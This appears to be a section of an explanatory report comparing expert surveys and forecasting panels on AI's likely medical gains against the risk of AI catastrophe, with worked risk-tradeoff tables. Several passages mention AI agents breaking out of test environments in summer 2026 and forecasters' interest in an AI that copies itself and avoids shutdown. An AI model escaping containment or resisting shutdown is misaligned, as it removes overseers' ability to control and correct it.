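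Other teams asked simpler questions. In 2022, Michael and colleagues asked specialists in language-processing AI whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Of the 327 who answered, about 5% of the people the team wanted to reach, 36% agreed. A person could agree while giving such a catastrophe only a 1% chance, and agreeing doesn't imply any belief in extinction, because a nuclear war might leave billions of survivors. In 2023, the Generation Lab asked 216 computer science professors where "we will land with AI in the end", and 72% were optimistic while 17% were pessimistic. The optimistic share is close to Grace's 68%, but the professors had no way to say that they were optimistic and also saw a small chance of disaster.

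### Do AI researchers know about medicine or catastrophe?

AI researchers understand how developers train models and how those models fail. To estimate the chance of extinction, they also need to judge how companies, governments and armies would behave, and how hard it would be to kill everyone. Estimating the benefits requires knowing why drugs fail in trials and whether ageing is reversible. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their survey respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting, and may know little about the non-technical factors that affect the outcome.

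The respondents' forecasts about AI haven't been especially accurate. In 2023 they expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-unsolved problem in mathematics, which means they didn't give it an even chance of solving one until at least 2043. But Mills reported that an unreleased version of Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis by November 2026. This doesn't show that their predictions about outcomes are wrong. But if powerful AI arrives decades sooner than they assumed, researchers will have less time to make it safe, and some of those who gave 5% might now give a higher figure.

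Researchers' technical knowledge does matter on a few questions. Grace's team asked how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043 would have each of 11 traits. The median respondent rated only "Take actions to attain power" as less likely than not. This supports people who doubt that AI would seek power, a premise of the argument from misalignment. But the team also presented a version of that argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns that an advanced AI may give people exactly what they ask for rather than what they want. Among respondents, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI.

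Researchers with long experience in their area are slightly less worried. Among those with at least 20 years in it, 48% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. They may have better judgment, or they may be attached to older methods that worked less well. Since nearly half of them share the worry, it is hard to dismiss as youthful panic.

The surveys contain much less about medicine. Grace's example of an "extremely good" outcome was "rapid growth in human flourishing", which could include a cure for ageing, but respondents may have been thinking of wealth, leisure or scientific discovery. The UCL team asked how governments should change their funding for AI research and found clear support for healthcare and education, and much less for military uses. This shows that researchers want AI to help patients, but not whether they expect it to cure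 most diseases. The Pew Research Center compared 1,013 AI experts with the public and found the experts more optimistic about the technology, though both groups wanted more regulation. AI experts' opinions deserve more weight than drug developers' on misalignment, but less on medicine.

A better estimate of the medical benefits and the existential risk would require asking different people about each. Biologists and clinical trial specialists could estimate how much a superintelligence would speed up medicine, and AI researchers could estimate how likely it would be to escape control. Forecasting tournaments partly do this by bringing specialists together with people who have a record of accurate predictions.

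### How much risk would they accept for a cure?

Neither Grace and colleagues nor O'Donovan and colleagues report asking what risk of extinction researchers would accept in return for a cure for ageing, so their results can't show whether experts support that trade. A researcher who puts the risk at 5% might accept it for a thousand years of healthy life, or might refuse any risk above one in a million. Scott Aaronson's personal limit of 2% is one of the few that anyone in the field has stated publicly.

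Both sides of the debate nevertheless cite these surveys. Supporters of speed can say that 68% of researchers expect good outcomes, and supporters of a ban can say that more than half see at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad one. Each side combines the same estimates with its own view of how much risk is acceptable. On a person-affecting view, if the only choice is between launching and never launching, a 5% risk is far below Bostrom's limit, but it is far too high for someone who counts future generations and can wait.

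O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 77% gave priority to designing AI with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" over pursuing AGI directly. This answer favors caution but leaves open what counts as acceptable, so two people who chose it could differ by a factor of a thousand in how much risk they would accept.

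The closest evidence comes from outside AI research. *AI and the Future of National Security* describes a survey of national security leaders that the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, ran between April and July 2026. Respondents compared their estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe with the highest risk at which they would still push to keep the United States ahead in AI. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61% said the risk had already reached or passed their limit.

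The survey question is unusually useful because it asks for both a probability and a limit. But the benefit it offered was national leadership rather than longer life, and the respondents were experts on security, not AI. They might accept more risk for a cure that could save their parents. They might also accept less risk now, because the survey closed before the incidents in which advanced models escaped their developers' control.

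A survey asking what risk of extinction people would accept for a cure for ageing would have to specify both the cure and the alternative. Respondents would need to know whether the cure was certain, whether it would make old people young again, and whether everyone would get it. They would also need to know whether the alternative was never building superintelligence or building a safer one ten years later. The young can gain from a delay that the old would not survive, so a researcher's answer might depend more on these details and on the researcher's age than on knowledge of AI.

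## What do forecasting panels expect for health and for catastrophe?

The surveys of AI researchers covered extinction but hardly covered medicine. Between May and July 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) forecast both health and catastrophe, using the same scenarios for AI progress. The median expert expects American life expectancy in 2100 to be ten years higher if AI progresses rapidly than if it progresses slowly. The median expert also puts the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity at 10% with rapid progress and 2% with slow progress.

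### The panel and its scenarios

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts who began answering monthly surveys in June 2025. They are computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people who work in the AI industry. Medicine is not one of the categories, so the panel's health forecasts come mostly from people who know more about AI or economics than about disease. About 60 superforecasters and more than a thousand members of the public answer the same questions. Most of the superforecasters earned the title by ranking in the top 2% for accuracy in a US government forecasting tournament.

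The scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of 2030, not how widely people use it. In the slow scenario, AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student but rarely finds new solutions to hard problems, so people still make nearly all scientific breakthroughs. In the rapid scenario, AI can surpass the best human minds and finish years of research in days, weeks or months. Its description includes "bespoke cancer cures". This level of ability is close to superintelligence, and to what Amodei calls powerful AI. A moderate scenario lies in between.

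Part of the slow scenario is already out of date, because AI has since proved the Riemann hypothesis.

### Ten more years of life

American life expectancy is now about 79. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that, in LEAP's tenth wave of questions, the median expert expects life expectancy to reach 85 by 2100 if AI progress is slow and 95 if it is rapid.

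This is a cautious forecast for a world that has had AI better than the best scientists for 70 years. American life expectancy rose by about 13 years between 1946 and 2023, and the rapid forecast is a rise of 16 years over the next 77, or about 0.2 years per year. That is less than the 0.3 that Olshansky and his colleagues call radical life extension and consider implausible this century. On the Gompertz curve, 16 more years would require cutting death rates at every age by about three-quarters, which medicine could in principle do without slowing ageing.

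The forecast is also far below the 1,400 years in Bostrom's model, so the median expert evidently doesn't expect a complete cure for ageing by 2100, even with rapid AI progress.

However, a small chance of an enormous gain may barely affect a median. An expert who saw a 10% chance of a complete cure for ageing, and otherwise expected a life expectancy of 95, would still report a median of about 95, although the average would be about 225. The panel's economic forecasts do have such a long tail. With rapid progress, the median expert expects rich economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050 but sees a one in ten chance of at least 10%. Bostrom's case depends on averages, so a median of 95 doesn't refute it, though it does show that most of these experts don't expect his successful outcome.

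Many forecasters wrote that richer Americans would gain more years of life than poorer ones. Optimists thought AI would tackle the leading causes of death in ways that most people could afford. Others pointed out that people in Monaco and San Marino already live much longer than Americans, so American life expectancy could rise just by catching up.

The panel also forecast deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, which killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median expert expected 1.65 million deaths in 2050 with slow AI progress and 500,000 with rapid progress. Superforecasters and the public also expected fewer deaths with faster progress, but with smaller gaps between the scenarios.

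Saving over a million people a year would be a huge achievement, but it is much less than Amodei predicts. He expects medicine to prevent or treat nearly all natural infections within a decade of powerful AI, while the panel's forecast is for 20 years after. Many forecasters doubted that new AI-discovered treatments would make much difference in the near term, because most deaths from these diseases occur in poor places with weak health systems. Several thought AI might help more by reducing poverty. But the median expert expects developing economies to gain less from rapid AI progress than rich ones, growing about 6% a year in 2050, roughly the same rate as in the 2000s.

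### How many new drugs will AI discover?

A year earlier, for LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the panel estimated what share of sales of recently approved American drugs (those approved in the same year or the year before) would come from drugs that AI discovered.

| Year | Median expert | Median superforecaster | Median member of the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.6% | Similar | Similar |
| 2030 | 5% | Similar | Similar |
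| 2040 | 25% | 45% | 15% |

Superforecasters are usually a little more cautious than experts about AI, so their optimism here is unusual. The experts disagreed widely among themselves. A quarter of them expected a share of at least half in 2040, and another quarter expected less than a tenth.

Forecasters with low estimates mostly pointed to the ten years or so that a drug spends in trials and review. They also noted that AI-designed drugs had done well in phase I but no better than usual in phase II. Forecasters with high estimates thought that AI would be a standard tool by 2040 and that a few very successful drugs could dominate sales. Some of the disagreement was about what counts as "AI-discovered", a question that could come up as early as 2027 with the psoriasis drug zasocitinib.

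AI's share of drug sales is a poor measure of its benefit to health. It could reach 100% without anyone living longer if every company used AI to find the same number of drugs as before and the drugs were no better. Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026) cites a survey suggesting that the number of new drug programmes could grow by more than 10% in three to five years. That growth would be useful, but far smaller than the tenfold rise in major discoveries that Amodei imagines.

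### A one in ten chance of catastrophe

LEAP's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, was about AI's dangers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. The table gives the experts' median estimate of the chance of an AI-related catastrophe.

| By the end of | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
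|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% and attributes about two-thirds of that risk to AI. If progress is slow, the share attributed to AI is about 30%. Some forecasters found it hard to imagine a future catastrophe in which AI played no part, while others thought dangers unrelated to AI would remain serious.

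Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous, because it leaves governments and societies less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and frighten governments into acting. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Kraus on much the same question.

The panel does expect smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. Forecasters thought the most likely causes were errors that AI introduced into power grids and other critical systems, or cyberattacks.

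The forecasts of catastrophe leave out one kind of existential risk, a permanent dictatorship that kills relatively few people. The median expert gave about a 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten biggest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. Dictatorships can fall, so this would not in itself be an existential catastrophe, but Amodei fears that AI could make such a change permanent.

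Many of the same people expect AI to do good overall. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers the preceding wave, reports that 58% of experts and 70% of superforecasters said AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. All these answers came before the incidents of summer 2026, when AI agents broke out of their test environments, so some forecasters might now give higher risk estimates.

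### Are ten more years worth a 10% risk?

The panel forecast health and catastrophe separately and did not weigh them against each other. The calculation here is an illustration, not one of the panel's results.

Suppose the average living person has 40 years left and rapid AI progress would add ten. By Bostrom's reasoning, a 20% chance of everyone dying at once would exactly cancel this gain (1 − 40/50 = 0.2). The panel's estimate is 10%, so rapid progress would raise the average years left. Counting the 2% risk in the slow scenario raises the break-even risk to about 22%.

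Even on these favourable assumptions, the answer depends on how much people dislike risk. With Bostrom's middle value for risk aversion, the highest acceptable risk falls from 20% to 15%, so a 10% risk is still acceptable. But someone who would accept at most a 10% chance of death to double their remaining life should accept only about 3% for ten extra years, and would therefore refuse a 10% risk.

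Most people now alive would also gain far less than ten years, because they will die before the difference between the scenarios grows that large. It reaches ten years in 2100, when today's newborns will be 74 and half of the people now alive would be over 100. On the other hand, the catastrophe need not kill everyone, because the panel's definition covers any death toll above 10%. To show how much these two facts matter, the table gives the highest chance of an immediate catastrophe that people could accept without lowering their average remaining life.

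| Average gain if no catastrophe happens | Catastrophe kills everyone | Catastrophe kills half | Catastrophe kills a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 20% | 40% | Any |
| 5 years | 11% | 22% | Any |
| 2 years | 5% | 10% | 48% |

The panel's 10% is below nearly all these limits, but it is twice the limit when the gain is two years and everyone dies. The right row and column depend on how quickly the medical gains would arrive and how many people the catastrophe would kill, and the panel's headline forecasts include neither.

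The trade-off looks better than the table suggests because much of the risk comes late. In the rapid scenario, half of it comes after 2050, and a person who died in a catastrophe in 2060 would already have lived most of those 40 years. The life expectancy forecast covers only Americans, so the gains might differ elsewhere, while a catastrophe would affect the whole world.

Bostrom's formula allows for life to become better as well as longer, but forecasters expect little improvement in its quality. People around the world rated their lives at 5.44 out of 10 on average in 2025. Most median forecasts for 2040 are only about 5.5 to 5.6, however fast AI advances. Some forecasters pointed out that even the COVID-19 pandemic barely changed the global average. If the median forecasts are right, there is no reason to count a year of life after rapid AI progress as worth two of today's.

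A bigger problem is that each forecast assumes AI has reached a certain level by 2030, whatever the cause. Progress might be slow because a war had cut off the supply of chips, for example, and the war itself could shorten lives. Some of the ten-year difference might therefore come from such events rather than from AI, so the forecasts don't show what would happen if someone chose to speed AI up or slow it down.

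Even if progress is slow until 2030, superintelligence could still arrive, perhaps in 2060, with the benefit of better safety research. People in the slow scenario would then get many of the same cures later. Bostrom's choice between launching now and never launching is more extreme than any the panel considered.

The forecasts for infectious disease make rapid progress look much less favourable than those for life expectancy do. Rapid progress is forecast to add eight percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe that would kill at least 800 million of the people alive today. That is at least 64 million additional deaths on average. The forecast reduction in deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria would take about 56 years to save that many lives. The case for accepting the risk therefore depends on progress against the diseases of old age.

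### How likely is rapid progress?

Using these forecasts also requires knowing how likely each scenario is. For Murphy and colleagues' report, experts estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. The average expert's answer was 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. The first version of the report, in November 2025, wrongly described these figures as the chance that each scenario would best match the world in 2030.

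titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows why the share of a panel is not a probability. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 15% to choose it anyway if it doesn't. Her best forecast of the share is then 22.5%, more than twice the chance she gives to rapid progress itself.

The question came with three long scenarios, and at least one superforecaster said he had misread it. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario, but this couldn't fully repair the result because nobody can tell which question each person answered. The researchers said they had wanted a question they could score in 2030. They also said the error didn't affect the main findings, and titotal agreed that it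 didn't invalidate the rest of the report.

The correction doesn't change the forecasts of life expectancy and catastrophe, because those are conditional on a scenario coming true. But it does mean multiplying them by 23% and 28% wouldn't give a sound overall forecast.

The panel's later forecasts for AGI suggest that most experts thought rapid progress by 2030 was unlikely. LEAP defines AGI more strictly than usual, as an AI that outperforms the 90th percentile of professionals at nearly all the useful tasks in every desk job, at no more than five times the cost. In spring 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they would, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier. Multiplying 80% by 25% gives only about a 20% chance by 2039. Superforecasters expected AGI slightly sooner, in 2047.

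These dates look late given recent progress, and the panel has been raising its expectations. The share of experts who thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century" by 2040, comparable to electricity, rose from 38% in the summer of 2025 to 53% in the spring of 2026.

### Sceptics against worried experts

The gap between experts and superforecasters was much wider in an earlier tournament, the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people estimated the chances of disasters by 2100 and tried to persuade one another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause and a 6% chance of human extinction. Superforecasters gave 9% and 1%. The two groups were furthest apart on AI, where superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 0.38%.

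Few people changed their minds, although the organisers paid for persuasive arguments. Participants later said they had worked mostly through written comments, and one recalled waiting more than a week for replies. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

The experts were not a neutral sample. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats AI risk as one of its main causes, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The participants who best predicted other participants' answers gave lower estimates of risk. Their accuracy may reflect good judgment, or it may only show that they understood what the majority thought.

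In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller study to find out why people disagreed. It brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI. They read, wrote and held video calls for eight weeks. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried expert 31. Over the project, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried experts' fell from 25% to 20%.

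The worried experts and the sceptics could each summarise the other group's arguments well, so their disagreement wasn't simply a misunderstanding. Both groups put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at about 90%, but they disagreed about what would follow. The median worried expert expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

The two groups also had different starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The worried experts started from the fact that large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived, and feared that people would do no better against a more intelligent rival. The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a collapse in population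 or widespread misery, and the worried experts gave 40%.

That agreement about the long run matters for medicine. If the sceptics are right that the danger lies centuries away, people alive today could get most of the medical benefits before facing it. If the worried experts are right, the danger and the cures would arrive at about the same time. Their 20% estimate would be exactly at the limit for a ten-year gain if the catastrophe killed everyone immediately. The organisers chose the two groups for their strong disagreement with each other, so neither group's figure represents experts in general.

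The participants also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and could change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find an AI that could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but they expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. The escapes of summer 2026 are closer to the practical evidence sceptics wanted than anything available in 2023, though an AI that breaks out of a test has not shown that it can survive an attempt to shut it down.

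### How accurate have the forecasters been?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that both groups had badly underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave in 2022 to results that AI later achieved.

| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
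| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Superforecasters did worse on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both easily beat educated members of the public. Individual forecasters did not beat simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen.

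The same people overestimated climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. A handful of questions is too few to establish a rule. But medicine has something in common with both kinds of technology, so AI might design drugs sooner than the panel expects, while the trials, factories and clinics that people need could take longer.

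Some of LEAP's newer AI forecasts have also proved cautious. In 2025 its experts gave only a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. AI proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, little more than a year later. The forecast may still technically count as correct, because the question requires confirmation from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize.

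In spring 2026 the panel also predicted the longest programming task that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Task length was measured by the time a human expert would need. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, an Anthropic model tested at 3.1 hours, more than double the figure when the survey opened.

Not every group has underestimated AI's technical progress. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, participants in a separate survey were about right on AI test scores for 2025 but underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow. They were forecasting one year ahead, which is easier than forecasting three.

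In the 2022 tournament, the people who forecast AI well disagreed about its dangers. The most and least accurate forecasters gave similar estimates of long-term risk, and the correlation between accuracy and beliefs about risk was close to zero. The forecasters' record on AI is a reason to expect capable systems sooner than the median forecast, but it doesn't show whether the chance of catastrophe is nearer 0.12% or 20%.
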